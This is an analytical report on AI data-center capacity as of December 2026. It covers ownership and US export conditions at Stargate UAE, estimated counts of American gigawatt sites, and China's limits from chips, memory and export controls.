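Stargate UAE is part of a larger campus in Abu Dhabi that the US and UAE governments unveiled together in May 2025. The plan was for 5 GW, starting with a 1 GW data center, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, leads the project. It agreed to pay for the buildings and said that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the data center, as IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025) reports. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42.

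Epoch AI lists the first 200 MW of IT power as operational from December 1, 2026, but that date is a projection. The latest satellite image in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* is from November 2025, and the schedule is based partly on a comparison of the buildings with a similar one in Ajman. A week after the projected date, G42's subsidiary Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings and that the facility was "now entering its commissioning phase", according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Commissioning means testing the equipment before regular use, so it seems likely that the 200 MW existed in early December but was not yet fully in service.

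The chips' owner is also uncertain. Epoch AI names G42 as the "likely" owner. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both may buy 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings could hold about that many B300s. The UAE embassy in Washington has said that a first batch of advanced chips has arrived in the UAE, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

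#### The American conditions

The chips could go to Abu Dhabi only with American permission. The first approval, in November 2025, covered up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 systems or their equivalent, according to *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews.

In July 2026 the US government relaxed the terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members have the easiest access to controlled American goods. The UAE government and approved companies can now receive advanced chips without a license. Several conditions remain:

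- The approval is for named parties. The company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the approved list, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).
- Exporters must still check for sanctions and prohibited uses, and keep records.
- G42's permission may be temporary. ServerNews, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company can buy freely for at least nine months, which would run to about April 2027.

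Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) adds that the rule widens the licensing exceptions but leaves the underlying requirements in place. Restoring the old restrictions would therefore not require a new law.

The US government therefore has strong control over the site's growth but less over what is already built there. If officials took G42 off the approved list, the company would have no easy legal way to get more American chips. They could also obstruct a resale, because US export law covers transfers within a foreign country as well as shipments into it. But the installed chips would keep working, and to interfere with them the government would probably have to order OpenAI and Oracle to withdraw, which it could do through sanctions. Even then, G42 is an AI company and might be able to run the machines with its own staff, although repairs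 and software support would become harder.

US officials also normally need the host government's cooperation to inspect equipment abroad. They have more access to the data, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US courts order US companies to hand over data the companies control, even if it is stored in another country.

#### The law and the risks of the host country

The UAE government can't authorize the export of more Nvidia chips, but it has authority over the courts, the police and the electricity supply around the site. Article 21 of the country's constitution protects private property and allows the state to take it only for the public benefit, under the law and with fair compensation. Like the American rule, this makes seizure slower and more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

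If G42 owns the chips, the government may never need to seize them. A senior official controls G42, so the company and the government could simply agree. If Oracle owns them, the UAE would have to take property from a large American company and put its own future chip supply at risk. Control therefore depends heavily on who owns the chips, and Epoch AI's entry lists the owner only as "likely".

Location also exposes a site to dangers that contracts can't remove. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE has since been redesigning the project as a network of smaller sites with air defenses, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether the government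 had approved the new plan, and Khazna said in December that it was preparing the next phase of the existing campus. If the UAE spreads the capacity over places more than about 10 km apart, it could have a gigawatt of AI computing without a gigawatt site.

### Five tests of nationality

The table applies five possible tests to the four sites. The parent and the shareholder are those of the chip owner.

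| Test | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | US | US | US | UAE |
| Chip owner | Amazon (US) | SpaceX (US) | Oracle (US) | Probably G42 (UAE) |
| Parent company | Amazon (US) | SpaceX (US) | Oracle (US) | Probably G42 (UAE) |
| Largest or controlling shareholder | Probably Jeff Bezos (US) | Elon Musk (US) | Larry Ellison (US) | Probably Sheikh Tahnoon (UAE) |
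| Tenant | Anthropic (US) | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic (US) | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI (US) |

The three sites in the United States are American by every test. Stargate UAE is Emirati by location and probably by ownership, but American by tenant. If Oracle turned out to own the chips, the site would be Emirati only by location.

The parent company test matters when a business owns chips through a foreign subsidiary. Skadden notes that UAE subsidiaries of American companies can apply for the approved list. If such a subsidiary bought the chips, an Emirati company would legally own them, but managers in the United States would probably make the important decisions. Going by the ultimate parent keeps a subsidiary's place of registration from obscuring who controls the chips.

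A company's shareholders are a poor guide to who controls its sites unless one of them has voting control, as Musk does at SpaceX. The largest shareholder of a widely held company may own less than a tenth of it and have no practical say over a particular site. Investors also buy stakes in foreign companies, and ownership changes often. In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A minority stake would probably not let them decide what OpenAI runs in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

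### A rule for counting

One way to count gigawatt sites by country is to assign each site to the home country of the company that owns its chips, or of the owner's ultimate parent if it is a subsidiary, and to list the tenant and its country beside it. If several companies own chips at one site, its capacity should be divided between them, and any uncertainty about the owner should be marked. Stargate UAE would appear as "UAE (likely), tenant OpenAI (US)".

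The main reason to put the chip owner first is that ownership is harder to change than tenancy. SpaceX can replace Anthropic as a tenant on 90 days' notice, but replacing SpaceX as the owner would take a sale worth tens of billions of dollars. Ownership is also easier to establish, since Epoch AI sometimes can't tell how much of a site each tenant uses. Each chip normally has only one owner at a time, so dividing sites by owner avoids counting the same capacity twice.

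The best argument against the rule is that the tenant chooses which models to train and whom to serve, and those choices are why anyone cares about these sites. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* points out that most developers of the leading AI models do not own the chips they use. A ranking by owner would not credit Anthropic with New Carlisle or OpenAI with Abilene, even though each is the only listed user of its site. Nor would it credit Chinese companies with any capacity they rent abroad. This argument gets stronger as leases get longer and harder to cancel. An owner that has rented out all its chips for most of their useful life has sold nearly all their value, and its remaining role is closer to a lender's.

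This is a good reason to report tenants, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes separate estimates of the computing that developers use. But it is a weaker reason to rank individual sites by tenant, because the contracts that would show which tenants can count on keeping their access are mostly secret. The contracts at Colossus 2, the best documented of the four sites, turned out to be far shorter than their headline dates suggested.

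Counting by chip owner rather than by tenant changes which company gets credit for the three American sites, but not which country. For Stargate UAE, it would change the country. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1 GW of IT power around January 2028, if the UAE keeps it in one place. It would then probably count as an Emirati gigawatt site by chip owner and an American one by tenant.

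## How many gigawatt sites did US companies control in December 2026?

US companies controlled two gigawatt sites in early December 2026 when measured by IT power, and three when measured by facility power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle reach a gigawatt by either measure. Oracle's chips in Abilene draw less than a gigawatt, but cooling and other overheads bring the site's total above that level. These counts assign each site to the owner of its chips, but assigning it to the tenant would give the same numbers.

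| What has to reach 1 GW | US count, early December 2026 | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| IT power of one site | 2 | Colossus 2, New Carlisle |
| Facility power of one site | 3 | Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Stargate Abilene |
| IT power of one company in one metropolitan area, including ordinary cloud computing | Probably 4 or more | Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Google around Omaha, Google around Columbus |

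### The five largest sites

The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States, and American companies own the chips at each. The figures below are for the end of November 2026.

| Site | Chip owner | Tenant | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | about 1,740 | 1,475,000 |
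| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | about 1,240 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | about 1,180 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 810 to 950 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 | 760 to 890 | 769,000 |

Abilene's facility power is based on Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building, or 1,176 MW for all eight. The figures for the other sites use the default peak PUE, which is 1.4 for SpaceX and 1.2 for Amazon. Prometheus and Atlanta have ranges because they are the borderline cases.

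Whether Abilene counts as a gigawatt site depends on its peak PUE. At a peak PUE of 1.2, its facility power would be 989 MW, just short of a gigawatt, but 1.2 is probably too low for a site with air-cooled chillers.

Measuring sites by computing capacity would put Abilene second and New Carlisle third. It would also make "gigawatt site" a stricter label, because a gigawatt of IT power with current Nvidia chips provides 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e, and only Colossus 2 has that much.

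### The sites just below the line

Prometheus's facility power is 811 MW if its peak PUE is 1.2 and 946 MW if it is 1.4. For Atlanta, the figures are 763 MW and 890 MW. Neither site reaches a gigawatt, although Epoch AI expected in November 2025 that Prometheus would do so by May 2026 and that Atlanta would come close in March.

Prometheus would need a peak PUE of 1.48 to reach 1 GW, and Atlanta would need 1.57. Prometheus could plausibly have a higher PUE than Meta's other sites, since Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes a patchwork of weatherproof tents, conventional buildings and space in other companies' data centers. But even a PUE of 1.44, the average the Uptime Institute reports for data centers of 30 MW or more, would put Prometheus at 973 MW.

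The estimate that Prometheus reached 676 MW on November 30 may be a little early. On August 31, infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents next to one of the site's gas plants, and about 69% of that plant's turbine capacity was running. This was good evidence for the 471 MW that Epoch AI listed at the time. The increase to 676 MW is based on planning documents, which give dates for the gas plants ranging from the third quarter of 2026 to "late 2026". In early September, the turbines at the second plant were in place but not yet running. A delay at the second plant would leave Prometheus further below a gigawatt and would not change the count.

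Prometheus should pass a gigawatt of facility power in 2027. Epoch AI projects 740 MW of IT power there in mid-January, which would be enough at a peak PUE of 1.4. At a PUE of 1.2, the site would pass a gigawatt in July, when IT power is projected to reach 868 MW. It would not reach a gigawatt of IT power until about mid-2028, when another gas plant is due. Epoch AI so far projects no growth at Atlanta, although two more buildings, whose tenants are uncertain, are going up on the campus.

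In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, would have about 990,000 H100e by mid-November, more than any site had at the time. A satellite image from October 23 showed three buildings that looked finished from the outside, with all their chillers installed. Many cars and trucks were still parked beside them, so Epoch AI assumed that testing was under way and counted none of the site as operational.

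Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) now gives December 31 as the opening date for those buildings, with 448 MW of IT power and 510,000 H100e. The computing estimate has fallen by almost half, probably because Epoch AI now expects older chips in the first phase. Even if the buildings open on time, the site will have at most about 630 MW of facility power at the end of 2026. Epoch AI guesses that Meta owns the chips, but that is also uncertain.

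### How easily the count changes

The count by IT power had risen to two only about a week before the start of December. In early November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first at 1,037 MW and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, so only New Carlisle exceeded one gigawatt. On November 27, Epoch AI raised its estimates for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and added about 145,000 B300 chips to the site's estimated total.

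New Carlisle had also passed one gigawatt only recently. Until October 19, Epoch AI counted 16 buildings there with 910 MW. Buildings 17 and 18 then added the last 127 MW, though Epoch AI inferred their opening date. The latest satellite image, from June 3, showed roofs on both buildings, but workers were still installing the generators and cooling equipment around them. Epoch AI took the probable date the roofs were finished, added its usual five months, and then allowed four more for the unfinished equipment and testing.

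According to estimates available in early November, the United States had no site with a gigawatt of IT power before October 19. The number rose from zero to two in less than six weeks, partly because of better information about buildings that already existed.

SpaceX's own figures suggest that Colossus 2 had passed a gigawatt by the end of June 2026. The company told investors that it had 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute" across all its sites at that point, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 340 MW of IT power at SpaceX's older site in Memphis. If nameplate compute means IT power and SpaceX had no other large site, Colossus 2 had about 1,060 MW, the remainder.

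It may instead mean the power of the servers alone, which is how Epoch AI reads the similar phrase "compute power" in SpaceX's stock-market filing. Adding 14% for switches and storage would give 1,596 MW of IT power in total, including 1,256 MW at Colossus 2. That is very close to the revised estimate of 1,246 MW, but partly by luck, because 1.4 GW is a rounded number. The phrase could also refer to facility power, but that would leave only about 660 MW of IT power for Colossus 2, less than the server power in the company's filing.

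So Colossus 2 is the safer of the two by IT power. New Carlisle is only 3.7% above the threshold, and Epoch AI can't check the estimate with its cooling model because Amazon cools the buildings directly with outside air. New Carlisle would fall below the threshold if its last two buildings opened late or the estimate were slightly too high. It is more safely above the threshold by facility power, because the first 16 buildings alone come to about 1,090 MW.

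Abilene is the least certain of the three sites that pass by facility power. Oracle had delivered six buildings by September 10, totaling 882 MW at 147 MW each. A seventh would bring the site to 1,029 MW, so Abilene passes if at least one of the last two buildings was running by December. Epoch AI estimates that both were running from November 1.

### The expected number of sites

A count treats a site at 1,037 MW as certainly over the line and one at 950 MW as certainly under it. An alternative is to estimate each site's chance of truly exceeding a gigawatt and add up the chances. The calculation below assumes that Epoch AI's error range, a factor of 1.4 for 80% of estimates, applies equally to every site and that the errors are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of the estimate. For Colossus 2:

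1. The middle 80% of a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side, so one standard deviation is ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28 = 0.263.
2. The estimate of 1.246 GW is ln 1.246 = 0.220 above the threshold, or 0.84 standard deviations.
3. The chance that the true value is above the threshold is therefore about 0.80.

The same steps work for the other sites, and for facility power if its errors are about as large. For Prometheus and Atlanta, the facility column uses a peak PUE of 1.3.

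| Site | Chance of exceeding 1 GW of IT power | Chance of exceeding 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| New Carlisle | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Stargate Abilene | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Meta Prometheus | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Expected number of sites | about 1.7 | about 3.1 |

Both totals are close to the simple counts of two and three. If the errors at different sites are also independent, there is a 6% chance that none of the five sites had a gigawatt of IT power, a 35% chance that exactly one did, a 44% chance that exactly two did, and a 15% chance that three or more did. In practice, some errors are shared because the researchers apply the same models and default values to many sites. Shared errors would leave the expected number at 1.7 but make the extreme outcomes more likely.

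The weakest assumption is that every estimate is equally uncertain. Crusoe's and Oracle's own figures support the estimate for Abilene, so the true value there is very unlikely to be above a gigawatt. SpaceX's filing and its figures for investors support the estimate for Colossus 2. Changing the chances of being above a gigawatt to 0.02 for Abilene and 0.95 for Colossus 2 seems reasonable and lowers the total only slightly, to 1.6.

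The highest of the 99 uncertain estimates are also more likely to be too high than too low, because an overestimate moves a site up the ranking. This matters most for New Carlisle, which has little room for error. Two sites is still the most likely count by IT power, but one would not be surprising.

### Counting whole metropolitan areas

Google has no site among the five largest, mainly because it spreads its data centers over several campuses in the same region. Data Center Richness describes a SemiAnalysis ranking from around the start of 2026 in which Google's Columbus cluster had more than a gigawatt of computing capacity. The Omaha cluster ranked higher, so it presumably also had more than a gigawatt.

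Google's four campuses around Columbus cover more than 1,100 acres in three counties, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. They are too spread out to count as one site under Epoch AI's rule of thumb of about 10 km. In its June 2026 data, Epoch AI listed Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster as separate Google sites. It did the same for Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs, which form the other cluster.

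It is less clear whether the clusters around Columbus and Omaha belong in a count of *AI* sites, because neither seems to have had a gigawatt of IT power for AI alone. Only about 500 MW of the capacity around Columbus served AI at the time of the ranking. The three sites there in Epoch AI's data had about 440,000 H100e then, and the June projections would bring them to about 640,000 by late December. If AI power grew in the same proportion, it would reach about 730 MW, though newer chips would need less. The three sites around Omaha had about 380,000 H100e in mid-2026, which would take around 435 MW at the same power per H100e as Columbus. The real figures may be higher for both clusters, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024.

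The metropolitan count of four is therefore right only if it includes ordinary cloud computing. It is also a minimum, since other large cloud regions might qualify by the same standard.

It can make sense to count linked campuses as one site, because companies increasingly train models across them. But widening the boundary quickly makes the count less meaningful. Measured AI notes that the main Google and Meta campuses in New Albany face each other across Beech Road. A definition based only on distance would merge these two competitors' data centers into one site. In Memphis, a wider boundary would add Colossus 1's 340 MW to Colossus 2 without changing the number of gigawatt sites.

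### Sites planned for 2028

Planned capacity is much larger than operational capacity. The five sites with the largest projected IT power would each reach at least 1.75 GW. These figures come from Epoch AI's ranking, as revised on November 27.

| Site | Chip owner | Projected IT power (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 2,064 | 2028 |
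| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,776 | 2027 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 | 2028 |

Together they would have 9.8 GW, equal to more than 60% of the IT power that all 99 sites in the database have now. Epoch AI expects QTS Cedar Rapids to reach 1,133 MW in November 2027. Including that site and Prometheus, at least seven sites in the United States would exceed a gigawatt of IT power by around mid-2028.

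These projections cover only sites where construction has begun, and some are well supported. At New Carlisle, for example, Amazon's May 2026 air permit application indicates the power of 14 more buildings. Epoch AI expects them to take a year and ten months from that point, as the earlier buildings did. But a single revision can still change a projection a lot. The Hyperion revision raised that site's projection from 1,632 MW to 2,064 MW, and on December 2, Epoch AI more than doubled its projection for a Google site in Cedar Rapids, from 261 MW to 582 MW.

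Company announcements are even less reliable. According to Fortune, Musk told investors in August that SpaceX had a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling capacity by the end of 2027, and would probably get close to 15 GW even with delays. Twenty gigawatts is about the facility power of all 99 tracked sites combined. For the end of 2026, SpaceX expected just over 2 GW of nameplate compute, a much smaller increase from the 1.4 GW it reported for June.

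Musk then posted on December 6 that IT power at Colossus 2 would double in about 30 days, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language news item *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. That would mean about 2.5 GW in early January 2027, well above the 1,776 MW that Epoch AI projects for the finished site. Musk's gigawatt claim in January was premature, so it makes sense to wait for images or a filing before accepting this one. The doubling would not change the number of gigawatt sites, because Colossus 2 already counts as one.

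OpenAI's Stargate project has seven sites in the United States and a planned cost of $500 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* finds that builders have started at all of them, early enough to finish by 2029. It also lists several obstacles:

- Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and there is local opposition to the Michigan site.
- Financing and equipment are hard to arrange at this scale.
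- Plans can change even after construction begins, as they did with the Abilene expansion.

Companies have also reported the power of Stargate sites inconsistently, so a total based on their announcements may be wrong even if every site goes ahead.

### The US share of the world's AI computing

The latest estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* on October 27, 2026, is that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. It is based on customs records and estimates of domestic chip production. China comes second with about 10%. The US share has probably been fairly stable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that in early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the 500 systems in its dataset. The two studies measure different things, so the three-point difference doesn't show a decline.

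Both figures are based on location rather than ownership. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The share for all US companies must be higher, because the 71% excludes SpaceX and cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Some of that computing is abroad, since American hyperscalers often build in other countries. According to *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, and outside investors or developers own part of some data centers it credits to technology companies.

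Most of the American lead in AI computing is in data centers too small to count as gigawatt sites. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle together have 2.3 GW of IT power, about 15% of the total in Epoch AI's database. The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI computing, so the two sites would have roughly 7% of the world total if the data centers missing from the database do about as much computing per watt. Because the coverage estimate is very uncertain, the share could be anywhere from 4% to 11%.

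## How close are China's companies to a gigawatt site?

As far as outsiders can tell, no Chinese company controlled a gigawatt site in early December 2026. The largest site that Epoch AI has measured in China had 221 MW of IT power, less than a fifth as much as Colossus 2. Bloomberg reported in July that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai had finished a gigawatt data center but gave no location, so outsiders can't check the claim. China has the electricity and the builders for a site of this size but is short of chips, largely because of US export controls.

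### The measured sites

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW | Projected IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 108,000 | 490 | 700 |
| Huawei Wuhu | Nvidia H20, several Huawei Ascend models | 197 | 53,000 | 270 | 453 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | 351 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 | 169 |

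Together, the four have 757 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 274,000 H100s. That is about 60% of Colossus 2's power but only 19% of its computing capacity.

The computing estimates are less certain than the power estimates. On November 6, Epoch AI cut its computing estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after adding the weaker H20 to its list of chips at the site, while the power estimate barely changed. No plausible error in the power estimates is large enough to put any of these sites at a gigawatt today. Ulanqab would have to use 4.5 times its estimated power, and Epoch AI expects most of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

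The campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, will probably come closest to a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* projects nine buildings with 700 MW of IT power in September 2027. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that would be 840 to 980 MW of facility power. Two more buildings should follow and, if they are of average size, would add about 155 MW of IT power. That would take the campus past a gigawatt of facility power, but not of IT power. It is unclear which company the campus should be counted under. VNET is a data center company, and Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, as the chip owner and tenant but marks both roles as speculative.

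Huawei's Horinger campus, also in Inner Mongolia, grew from 42 MW in June 2025 to 87 MW in May 2026 and 170 MW in August, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, revised on November 6. Another building should bring it to 216 MW in late December. Epoch AI based that date on the local government's September announcement that the building had passed a completion step, and allowed three more months to install the servers. One unconfirmed report says the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but only one new building was under construction in August 2026.

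Alibaba's Zhangbei site, near Beijing, has no projected growth. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* dates the site's latest expansion partly from a December 2025 image showing snow in the fan openings of some chillers. If those chillers had been running, their warm air would have melted the snow.

### The Z.ai claim

On July 20, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. The information came from one unnamed person, who did not disclose the chip supplier, location, cost or construction timeline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, as The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* reports. It is unclear how much of the site was running and whether the gigawatt referred to IT or facility power.

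The same person said that Z.ai had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Ulanqab gives an idea of how much power they would need, since Epoch AI estimates that it has 141,500 Ascend 910C chips on 221 MW:

1. 221,000 kW ÷ 141,500 chips = 1.56 kW of IT power per chip
2. 10,000 chips × 1.56 kW = 15.6 MW per cluster
3. 5 clusters × 15.6 MW = 78 MW

Five such clusters would therefore draw less than a tenth of a gigawatt. They are not evidence of a gigawatt, but they don't refute the claim either, because "more than 10,000" is only a minimum and Z.ai may use a different chip. TechNode (2026) also describes the clusters as additional to the new data center.

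At this ratio, a gigawatt of IT power would take about 640,000 chips. Huawei, the most likely supplier, shipped around 812,000 AI chips to all its customers in 2025. If the gigawatt is facility power and the peak PUE is 1.4, about 460,000 chips would be enough, which is more than half of Huawei's 2025 shipments.

The cost also casts doubt on a full gigawatt site. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Ulanqab at $8.4 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, a gigawatt would cost $38 billion. Z.ai had recently raised billions of dollars from investors and was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. A partner or a local government could have paid for much of the site, but the report mentioned neither.

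It seems most likely that Z.ai or a partner has buildings, and perhaps a power connection, designed for a gigawatt, with chips in a small part of them. Tom's Hardware notes that China can build the shell of a gigawatt data center much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. If the site's location were known, outsiders could settle most of this with satellite images. Until then, the site should be listed as a claim, not counted as operational.

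### What a Chinese gigawatt would buy

Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. A gigawatt site with Horinger's mix of chips would therefore have about 480,000 H100e, roughly what New Carlisle had in December 2025. Matching Colossus 2 with that mix would take 3.1 GW.

These figures compare peak speeds, and the difference in practice is probably larger. The Ascend 910C's peak speed is about 0.76 H100e, but McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found it performed about 60% as well as an H100. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

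Huawei's next chips could provide even less computing per megawatt. The last building projected for Horinger would use the new Ascend 950DT and add 135 MW but only about 37,000 H100e, or 270 per megawatt. At 8-bit precision, the 950DT is half as fast as an H100 and slower than the 910C. Its memory is faster, though, so it should do better at serving users than this measure suggests. Nvidia's efficiency is improving rapidly, and a gigawatt of its Rubin chips would provide more than ten times as much peak computing as a gigawatt of 950DTs.

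### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. Nvidia responded with slower versions for the Chinese market, including the H20 chips in Zhangbei and Wuhu. The controls directly caused these chips' low computing capacity per megawatt.

In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who opposed the decision, calculated that if Nvidia sold three million H200s to China in 2026 and four companies shared them equally, each company's 750,000 chips would be enough for a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest one then operating.

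Actual sales were tiny by comparison. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, pressed staff to speed up approvals. But he told Congress on July 14, 2026 that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the two full allowances would have equaled about three quarters of the computing at the four measured sites.

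Much of the resistance came from Beijing, which refused most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop all H200 sales in China. Jensen Huang has since returned as chief executive and was again defending licensed sales in early December, so the halt may not last. For now, Chinese companies have almost no legal way to import chips good enough for a competitive gigawatt site.

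### Chip manufacturing

China's own chips can't yet fill the gap. The US and its allies restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, isn't allowed to make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. Huawei therefore depends on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin. Fewer than half of SMIC's chips in this class reportedly worked in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei made the processing dies in the Ascend 950 about 40% smaller than those in the 910C.

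Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips, equal to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's output for the year would have less computing capacity than the Stargate site in Abilene.

The same output looks much larger when measured by power. At 1.56 kW each, 1.5 million chips would draw about 2.3 GW, so Huawei could fill a gigawatt site with more than 40% of a year's production. A Chinese gigawatt site is therefore possible with Chinese chips, but it would leave far fewer for other buyers, and Huawei's chips currently go to many different companies.

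### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the tightest limit in 2026. AI chips need to move data in and out of their processors very quickly, and leading chips do this with *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. South Korean companies supplied much of China's HBM until the United States restricted exports in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million stacks by then, but Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026.

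Its estimate of Huawei's production for the year shows how little of it relies on Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would draw roughly 400 MW, less than half a gigawatt. Huawei can add the 950PR, but that chip's slower memory makes it suitable mainly for the stage of inference when a model reads the prompt.

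CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is expanding HBM production quickly, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. By then the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will matter more, because Nvidia will pair about nine times as much computing power with each gigabyte of memory. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year, enough for many large sites but only 12 to 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

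### Smuggling

Components are one of two points in the supply chain where smuggling has helped China. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million processing dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Blablová and Rahman report that the official customer was another Chinese company, Sophgo, and that TSMC stopped supplying it and reported the case. Many of the Ascend chips in use today contain these dies, so judging China's factories by its existing sites would overestimate what they can make without outside help.

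The other is finished computers with Nvidia chips. Huang told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that they were being smuggled into China, but said Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said chips could be diverted at several points on the way to a data center (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China*, 2026). Congress is considering bills that would tighten the controls, including one that would have the Commerce Department track the chips.

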